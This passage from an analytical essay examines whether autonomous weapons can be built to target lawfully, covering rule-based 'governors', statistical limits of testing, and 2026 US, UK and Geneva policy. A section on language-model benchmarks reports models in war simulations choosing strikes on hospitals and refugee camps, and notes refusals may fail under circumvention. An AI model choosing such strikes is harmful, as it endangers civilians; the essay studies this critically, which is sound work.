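The governor decides *P* using a grid with five levels of military necessity and four levels of civilian harm. It permits no harm at necessity level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm at level 5. Arkin's group invented these entries for the demonstration.

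Engineers could verify this logic because it consists of true-or-false conditions and a grid with 20 cells. In that respect, the governor is much more like Ammann's traffic-light kernel than a neural network.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In one demonstration, the simulated drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it has permission to attack. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone's control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy target in the demonstration.

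The governor determines that the attack violates no prohibition and that the obligation to attack convoys applies. It then searches the available weapons and release points and rejects any that would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It selects a 500-pound bomb and a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The grid allows low civilian harm for this convoy, so the attack goes ahead.

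The table shows where each input to that decision comes from.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The vehicles are an enemy convoy | The perceptual system supplies the label and a degree of certainty |
| The certainty is high enough | The governor compares it with a threshold that people set before the mission |
| The convoy is inside the zone | The governor computes this from the convoy's position and a map that people drew |
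| One of the buildings is a hospital | The map or the perceptual system supplies this |
| The target's military necessity | People supply the level |
| The attack violates no prohibition | The governor computes this from the inputs above |
| An obligation applies | The governor computes this from an order that people wrote |
| Expected civilian harm | The governor computes this from positions and invented blast radii |
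| That much harm is acceptable | The governor looks this up in a grid that people filled in |

The governor only applies logic and arithmetic to inputs from other components or people. Those inputs already included judgments about whether the vehicles were military and how important the convoy was.

In a second demonstration, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. None of the prohibitions published with the demonstration would protect the mourners if the funeral were in an ordinary field. The governor also relies on the perceptual system's judgment that the mourners are soldiers and not soldiers' families.

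The governor's procedure even covers the soldier behind the wall. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot must treat him as a non-combatant and call friendly forces to take him prisoner. This rule would save the unconscious soldier if the governor received input from another component that he was wounded, but the drone's camera cannot provide that information.

### Fourteen switches

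In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, the independent researcher Musandu (2014) proposed an alternative to Arkin's governor. He objected that the governor only suppresses attacks that something else has proposed, that it cannot learn, and that it might block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon would be useless.

In his design, a weapon fires only after generating a "codified key" from its sensor readings. The key is a time-stamped record divided into segments. One segment gives the nature of the target, such as hostile, friendly or neutral, and another says whether it is a "combatant or non-combatant". The key then triggers one of 14 switch rules. Some rules start an attack, others prevent or abort it, and one invites a human operator to carry it out.

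Suppose a soldier surrenders when the weapon signals him to. Rule 8 then requires the weapon to keep tracking him but not to attack. If the key also triggers a rule to attack an aggressor, perhaps because he fired a moment earlier, the weapon detects the conflict and waits for a new key. Engineers could easily program and verify both steps.

However, the proposal doesn't explain how the weapon would recognise that the soldier had complied. It lists relevant characteristics, such as movement, voice and markings, but leaves future designers to work out how to interpret them. The segment for "combatant or non-combatant" likewise stores an answer without specifying how to find it. Rule 8 would not protect the unconscious soldier either, because he cannot comply with a demand.

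Another rule aborts a missile in flight if it "deduces" that what looked like a man planting a roadside bomb is a toddler playing marbles. Almost all the difficulty is in making that deduction.

Unlike Arkin, Musandu leaves military necessity to the people who deploy the weapon. He also allows machine learning inside both the key generator and the switching system. If designers used machine learning in the switching system, they would lose the main advantage of fixed rules, which is that engineers can check them.

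### The facts that the rules take as given

Both designs apply legal rules to estimated facts. Let *x* be the facts about a target, *x̂* the machine's estimate of them, and *L* the legal rules. The law requires *L*(*x*), but the machine computes *L*(*x̂*). A proof that programmers wrote *L* correctly does not show whether *x̂* is right.

Suppose people set the certainty threshold at 90%, and the perceptual system's scores are calibrated, meaning that nine out of ten targets scored at 90% are combatants. Up to one in ten of the targets that pass could then be non-combatants, even if the governor's logic is perfect. A higher threshold reduces the error, but scores that are calibrated in one district may not be calibrated in another.

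The computer scientist Noel Sharkey made this objection in 2008, arguing that robots could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. He cited poor sensors and the lack of a definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. Additional Protocol I defines civilians mainly by what they are not, and a lawyer can apply that definition more easily than a machine relying on a camera.

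Musandu replied that Sharkey's claim overlooked the wide range of machine-learning methods, but he also complained that a leading image-recognition system of the time was only 15.8% accurate across 20,000 categories. Better computer vision has since weakened Sharkey's point about recognition much more than his point about definitions.

Arkin acknowledged that accurate discrimination was a major assumption of his research, and he expected technology to achieve it eventually. His prototype shows what a machine could do if it were given accurate labels, and was not meant to show that a machine could produce them.

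### Open texture

Perfect information would still leave a second difficulty, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is unclear. More facts about the roller skates would not help, because the people who wrote the rule never decided what they wanted in that case. Someone has to decide whether the rule covers them, and that decision partly determines what the rule is.

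Hart gave two reasons for this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aims are indeterminate until an unforeseen case forces them to weigh one aim against another. He accepted that the law could be applied mechanically in a world with a finite number of features whose combinations were all known in advance.

An interlock partly fits that description, since a finite table could in principle list an answer for every possible record of its signals. But someone would have to fill in the table, including the rows for situations that no lawyer has considered. In those rows, *C*(*w*) has no value, 1 or 0, until somebody decides, so a rule meant to encode *C* has no correct answer to match.

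The law of targeting has many terms of this kind. A commercial satellite might carry an army's messages along with the internet traffic of several neutral countries. Lawyers could know every fact about it and still disagree about whether destroying it offers a "definite military advantage", or whether the harm to civilians would be "excessive". *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) describes an effort by some US military lawyers to define how the law applies to large-scale wars they expect the US to fight, for example against China, which suggests that many of the answers are not yet settled.

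The philosopher Peter Asaro went further in 2012, arguing that a human being must make the decision to kill because applying the rules on distinction and proportionality, unlike the rules of chess, takes interpretation. His point about interpretation supports the claim that no interlock can encode lawfulness. But his claim that a human must decide would still need a defence if machines could interpret the law well.

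In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Michael Schmitt doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well on their own. But he thought commanders could set conservative limits in advance on how much civilian harm would be acceptable in an attack on a given type of target. Armed forces already use a partly mechanical procedure to estimate such harm.

Arkin's grid is a simple version of this idea, and it shows where people have to make the legal judgment. Somebody must decide whether the convoy is at level 2 or level 3, and how many deaths count as "low". At level 5 the grid permits "high" harm without an upper limit, so no amount of civilian harm would count as excessive for the most important targets.

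Sharkey separated two tasks that discussions of proportionality often treat as one. The easy task is choosing the weapon and release point that harm the fewest civilians, which the governor does in the convoy demonstration. The hard task is deciding whether the attack is worth the remaining harm, and for that the governor relies on the grid.

Other critics worry about how such numbers affect the people who use them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that turning complex, context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds can narrow a commander's judgment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War and warns that it may make civilian harm seem normal.

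Designers can avoid much of the open texture with a one-sided rule. For example, a rule that permits an attack only when the expected civilian harm is zero doesn't need to define "excessive". The problem of finding the facts is harder to avoid, because the weapon still has to detect whether any civilians are nearby. Missing facts are therefore a more serious obstacle to an interlock than open texture.

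### Must a machine do better than a soldier?

Arkin argues for the governor largely by comparing robots with humans. The publisher's page for his book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, quotes his hypothesis that robots can behave "more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

Arkin's reasons were that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while it gathers more information, that it doesn't act out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and that it could record violations by the humans around it. He also cited a US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

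Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons add that the law requires soldiers to make reasonable judgments, not infallible ones. On this view, it would be odd to reject a machine that made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced.

The comparison is most persuasive for deliberate crimes. Soldiers who massacre villagers usually know their victims are civilians, and a governor with a sound list of prohibitions would keep a robot from taking part unless somebody changed the list or the labels. The comparison is less persuasive for mistakes such as the Kabul strike, where the crew misread the evidence with no apparent wish to kill civilians. A robot's ability to wait would help there only if waiting produced information it could interpret.

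Thousands of drones with the same software could also repeat the same mistake, whereas a soldier's bad decision at one checkpoint does not automatically recur at every other checkpoint.

Suppose all these doubts were answered, and soldiers attacked an unlawful target in 5% of engagements and machines in 2% (both figures are invented). That would be a strong reason to use the machines, but it would not contradict the argument about interlocks, because the governor would still permit an unlawful attack in one engagement out of 50.

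### What language models know about the law

Arkin's rules were short enough to write by hand. Large language models, which learn from text, offer another approach because they can discuss the law without anyone first turning it into logic. Researchers began testing them on the law of armed conflict in 2025.

The simplest tests check whether a model refuses to help with an obvious crime. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models prompts that explicitly violated the law. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the test had 322 prompts, on matters such as targeting civilians and using prohibited weapons. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused over 98%. The framework paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, since they may not persist when users try to get round them or when a model acts with more autonomy.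 A test containing only unlawful requests also cannot show whether a model can tell lawful attacks from unlawful ones, because a program that refused everything would score 100%.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 language models knew the rules. They used language models to turn US military documents into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. Average scores ranged from about 81% to 95%, while guessing among three options would give about 33%.

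One test question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is "not excessive" and the attackers take feasible precautions. To answer correctly, the model has to recognise the rule but not judge whether 15 deaths are excessive. Another question is about a senior officer's financial disclosure form.

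Johns and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. They warn that high scores do not show readiness for autonomous use, partly because the test leaves out sensor uncertainty and enemy deception. Results from human rights law suggest how much the form of a test matters. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models' legal reasoning in that field on expert-validated scenarios, and overall scores ranged only from 0.339 to 0.577.

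A model that can state a rule may still not follow it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. In each, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, including strikes on targets such as a refugee camp and a civilian hospital. At least one country chose a civilian target in 16.7% of the simulations with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with LLaMA-3.1.

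These failures had little to do with finding the facts, because the menu named the targets. But LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation out of as many as 252 choices, with each country taking up to three actions per turn. Half of the menu options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison.

The most detailed test is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which based 136 scenarios on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to plan a course of action. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92.0% of the cases where a legal constraint applied. The three small models complied in 31.0% to 38.5% of those cases.

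The small models matter because a drone may have to carry its own computer and work without a radio link. When Li and colleagues compressed them further to save memory, the weakest model's score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. On a gaming laptop, even the compressed models met a five-second time limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five capable of it.

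Three of the nine language models under test also acted as judges. To help them, military lawyers broke legal principles such as proportionality into checklists. The researchers then compared five models' judgments with those of human experts in 27 cases. On average, the models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time with a checklist and 71.1% of the time without one.

The checklists clearly helped, but this is limited evidence that experts can write the law as rules, because the scenarios supplied the facts in words and there were only 27 cases. The remaining errors are also more serious than the averages suggest, because some were missed violations, and an interlock that missed a violation would permit an unlawful attack. The published percentages fit only a split of 13 lawful plans and 14 unlawful ones. On that split, the five judges together missed 11 of 70 violations with the checklists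 (about 16%) and 26 of 70 without them (about 37%).

### A learned judge in the firing circuit

Future models may do much better. If one reasoned about the law as well as the best military lawyers, a designer could let the circuit close only when the model judged an attack lawful. Firing would then depend on a competent legal judgment, which neither a map box nor Arkin's governor can provide.

A system that relied on a model's approval would no longer have the kind of interlock that the argument is about. Even if engineers made the model deterministic, they could not check it case by case, and to verify its answers they would need the specification of lawfulness that they lacked in the first place. As with the network's score, the circuit would guarantee only that the model had approved the attack.

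A learned judge is more useful as an additional veto. If *f* is a simple, verified rule and *m* is the model's answer, the circuit could close only when

*f* ∧ *m* = 1

The model can then block attacks that *f* permits but can never permit one that *f* blocks. Johns and colleagues suggest something similar for military planning, with a separate checker that flags doubtful outputs and sends them to a person. The guarantee comes entirely from *f*, so designers would lose part of it if they relaxed *f* because they trusted the model.

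The veto also depends on the information the model receives about the target. A good military lawyer who read the image network's description, "an enemy soldier lying behind a wall with a rifle beside him", would want to know whether the soldier is conscious. A good model might respond with the same question, and the drone would need some way to find out.

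## What can be promised about discrimination if not safety by design?

A manufacturer that cannot build an interlock to test whether a target is lawful can still try to measure how often its weapon strikes the wrong people. It would need figures for both the chance that the weapon fires unintentionally and the chance that an intended release strikes someone the law protects.

### Why a better interlock hardly changes the total

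Let *a* be the chance of an unintended release on a mission, and *b* the chance that an intended release strikes a protected person. Suppose that each mission includes one intended release unless an accident happens first, and, to be cautious, that every accidental release hits a protected person. The chance that the mission ends with a protected person being hit is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

If the interlock is as good as a nuclear weapon's, *a* is one in a billion. With an illustrative *b* of one in a hundred, the total is

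10⁻⁹ + (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 10⁻² ≈ 0.010000001

A perfect interlock would reduce this to 0.01, and one a thousand times worse would raise it only to about 0.010001. Over 10,000 missions, the weapon would hit protected people about 100 times, and the expected number of those hits caused by interlock failures would be 0.00001. Halving *b* would prevent about 50 hits.

Nuclear designers had good reason to concentrate on *a*. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and for a weapon that never leaves its bunker or submarine, accidental detonation is the main danger its designers can control. But armies buy drones to fire them, so *b* matters on almost every mission.

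An interlock can also lower *b* if its rule blocks some attacks that would have gone wrong, as a map box may do by keeping a drone out of a town. But that benefit comes from what the rule checks, so once the device is reasonably dependable, making it a thousand times more dependable adds almost nothing.

### What error-free trials can show

The obvious way to find *b* is to test the weapon. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

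(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore about

3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many error-free trials the rule requires and how long they would take at one a minute, day and night.

| Error rate to be ruled out | Error-free trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
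|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A serious test programme could cover the first three rows, but no physical test could cover the last. If soldiers attacked an unlawful target in 5% of engagements (an invented figure, used earlier), 60 good trials without an error would be enough to suggest that a machine did better.

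The figure of 3/*n* is an upper bound, and the true error rate may be far lower. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to rule out an error rate above one in a thousand. They might prefer to retrain the network and start again, but the retrained network is a different component, so the earlier error-free trials do not automatically count in its favour.

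Nuclear engineers avoided part of this arithmetic by multiplying the failure rates of independent subsystems. A weapon designer might likewise require two recognisers, one using an ordinary camera and one using heat, to agree before an attack. If each wrongly accepted one protected person in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would wrongly accept the same person in one case in a million. But both may classify the unconscious soldier behind the wall as a fighter, because neither image shows that the soldier is unconscious. If the second recogniser also accepts half of the protected people whom the first wrongly accepts, the combined rate is one in 2,000.

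### Why the trials may not represent the war

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations in which people will use the weapon. The trials are not independent if a tester films 30 scenes and makes 100 slight variations of each. If the variations of a scene always give the same result, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the bound is about one in ten.

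Resemblance is harder to achieve. Let *u* be the share of real engagements that belong to types the tests left out. The testers know nothing about how the weapon behaves in those, so in the worst case it always errs, and the most they can claim is

*p* ≤ (1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

With *u* at 1%, the bound is about 1.1% after 3,000 trials and still 1% after three billion. To support a claim of one in a billion, the testers would have to show that fewer than one engagement in a billion will be of a type they left out, which they cannot do from the trials themselves.

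A simulator can run three billion trials in about five weeks, at 1,000 a second, but it does not remove this difficulty. A simulated wounded soldier moves or lies still as a programmer expected, which may not be how a real one behaves.

The mix of people matters as well as the types of situation. Suppose 3,000 protected people walk past a weapon on a test range and it would have fired at none of them. Its error rate is then at most about one in 1,000 for each protected person it meets. In the district with 950 civilians and 50 fighters, that rate would allow an average of up to 0.95 wrongful attacks. If the weapon also attacked 45 of the fighters, about 2% of its releases could strike civilians. That figure would be much lower in a district with few civilians, so a test certificate would have to include the assumed population.

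Even if the tests match the battlefield well, an enemy can change the situations the weapon meets. The bound assumes that each engagement is drawn at random from the same pool of situations as the tests, but the enemy partly chooses the situation. If a situation that fools the weapon turns up by chance in one trial out of 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials will miss it. If the enemy discovers it and arranges it in one engagement out of ten, perhaps by fixing decoy equipment to civilian lorries, the error rate becomes at least 10%.

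Records from actual combat would come from the right battlefield, but often nobody establishes who the dead were. Suppose that only a fraction *d* of wrongful strikes ever comes to light. After *n* strikes without a known error, the bound is

3/(*n* × *d*)

If one wrongful strike in ten comes to light, 3,000 strikes with no known wrongful ones show only that the rate of wrongful strikes is below about one in 100. The Kabul strike of 2021 would have counted as a success until the Pentagon admitted its mistake more than two weeks later. Learning the rate from combat also means that protected people die each time an error is added to the data.

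Nuclear designers avoid these problems because they can rely on physics instead of most of the trials. A capacitor built to melt at a low temperature will do so in a laboratory furnace and in a burning bomber, and no enemy can change its melting point. For a few targets, such as a missile flying straight at a warship, designers of autonomous weapons can make a similar argument from speed and course. But no physical law connects a person's appearance from above with whether he has surrendered.

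### What American and British rules require

American policy does not forbid these weapons, contrary to "a number of news reports" that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects. Directive 3000.09 sets conditions instead, and the version of January 25, 2023 addresses the problem of representative trials. Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments and against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. The standard of testing must suit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. If the system changes after its main operational tests, including through machine learning, the developers must test it again.

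The directive also calls for something close to an interlock. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some categories are exempt from these reviews, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden attack. Military lawyers must still review every weapon.

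The directive sets no maximum error rate or required number of trials. Reviewers could approve a weapon after 300 error-free trials or demand 30,000, depending on what they consider sufficient.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive, and it is unclear whether a new version is in force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Other military guidance has moved towards more autonomy. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April foresees systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reported. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official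 told reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The British Ministry of Defence published its main rules on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. This Joint Service Publication is binding guidance for the ministry and the armed forces, and it covers military AI in general, not only weapons. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One of these, reliability, requires systems to perform "within acceptable performance parameters". The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those parameters, especially when a system learns or is used in a new setting. JSP 936 also makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical risks of AI in their organisations.

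This approach suits a learned component because it assumes that test results can go out of date. It leaves each project to decide what is acceptable. Walske's letter set two numerical limits for nuclear weapons, but neither the American nor the British text has an equivalent for discrimination.

### How the Geneva experts dealt with testing

The expert group in Geneva came closer to a common standard of evidence in its drafts than in its final report. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft, which included duties to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments" and to ensure that the functions that identify, select and engage targets were adequately predictable and reliable. The draft also prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires.

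States then argued over the wording during the last week of talks. The debate appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record. Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations". Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other state present, said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat and could accept adding "representativeness", a term the ICRC had apparently suggested. The United Kingdom thought simulations would not always be necessary if developers could establish a weapon's performance by other means.

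The other dispute was over how predictable a weapon has to be. Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the text required. Australia, France and Singapore favoured adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Either word would have made the requirement more realistic, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but a tester still would not have known whether to run 300 trials or 3 million.

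On September 3 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new draft. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he said the previous text required states to ensure an understanding of the weapon, which is difficult to do, so the new one would require them to ensure that the weapon "can be understood". He kept the disputed technical terms at that stage and tried to clarify them, because many delegations considered them important.

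The final text omits the terms. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for late changes, and adds that the text also dropped references to ethical considerations and to the weapons' design and development. The last week's cuts matter to engineers because design and development are when they can still change a target profile or choose better sensors.

The chair presented the adopted elements to a preparatory meeting a week later. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations transcript of that meeting, lists among them human judgment and control, measures for responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is a sensible condition, but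 a weapon could meet it and still have a high error rate, since a commander may fully understand that one release in a hundred will strike a protected person.

The report is not a treaty, and some states sought to keep it from being read as one. According to a United Nations transcript from September 4, Türkiye said that the elements created no new obligations and that it would carry out the legal reviews they mention only as far as its existing obligations required. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

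### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. Anews reported that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, and that it could be a binding protocol to the convention.

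The conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing law and which they can only regulate.

Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument remained open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what a large majority wants. Campaigners have named the General Assembly as another possible forum, where a majority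 could start negotiations without the consent of the main military powers. A treaty made that way might not bind the states most likely to build the weapons.

### Test, ban or rely on existing law

People who accept that no interlock guarantees lawful targeting still draw different conclusions about what governments should do.

Testing weapons physically on ranges, as Cummings recommends, is most useful if commanders then use them only in conditions like those of the tests, which keeps *u* small. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certification before the military awards a contract. This would give the military and Congress shared evidence about where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail.

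A certificate might truthfully state that in a certain stretch of desert, by daylight and against armoured vehicles, this version of the weapon strikes a protected person or object in fewer than one release in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An interlock could enforce the area and the hours. The certificate would also need the condition that the enemy does nothing the testers failed to consider, which no interlock can enforce. Testing also does not settle whether one in 1,000 is good enough. Somebody has to decide that, and military reviewers under pressure to field a weapon may be lenient.

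The ICRC's working paper proposes excluding the most difficult targets, people, by prohibiting autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned them. An earlier version of the experts' text limited all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The July draft left out this limit, and the ICRC wants the experts to restore it.

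The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law. It mentions the risk to wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that police would adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. These last two dangers do not depend on the error rate, so they would remain even if the weapons made no errors in testing.

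A practical advantage of a ban is that countries don't have to agree on an acceptable value of *b* or trust each other's tests. The disadvantage is that it would exclude a weapon even if good evidence showed that it harmed fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise use. How much this matters depends on whether anyone could produce such evidence for human targets. The problems of unknown status and adaptive enemies suggest that this would be very hard in most wars, though perhaps not in a siege of an isolated position from which all civilians had demonstrably left. People inside tanks and warships would also remain at risk, because the restriction to military objects does not require a weapon to detect that a crew has surrendered.

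The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough, as The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reported in March. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide the form of human control. A reasonable argument for this position is that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, whatever the technology, and that a new treaty might write into law assumptions about machines that soon prove wrong.

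But the position relies heavily on national reviews, because existing law does not specify how much evidence a reviewer needs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Ukraine's delegate pointed out in the September debate that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones. Two countries could test the same drone, find the same error rate and reach opposite conclusions, and most of the evidence would probably stay secret. To show that existing law suffices, the United States could publish the error rates its reviewers accept and the trials that support them.
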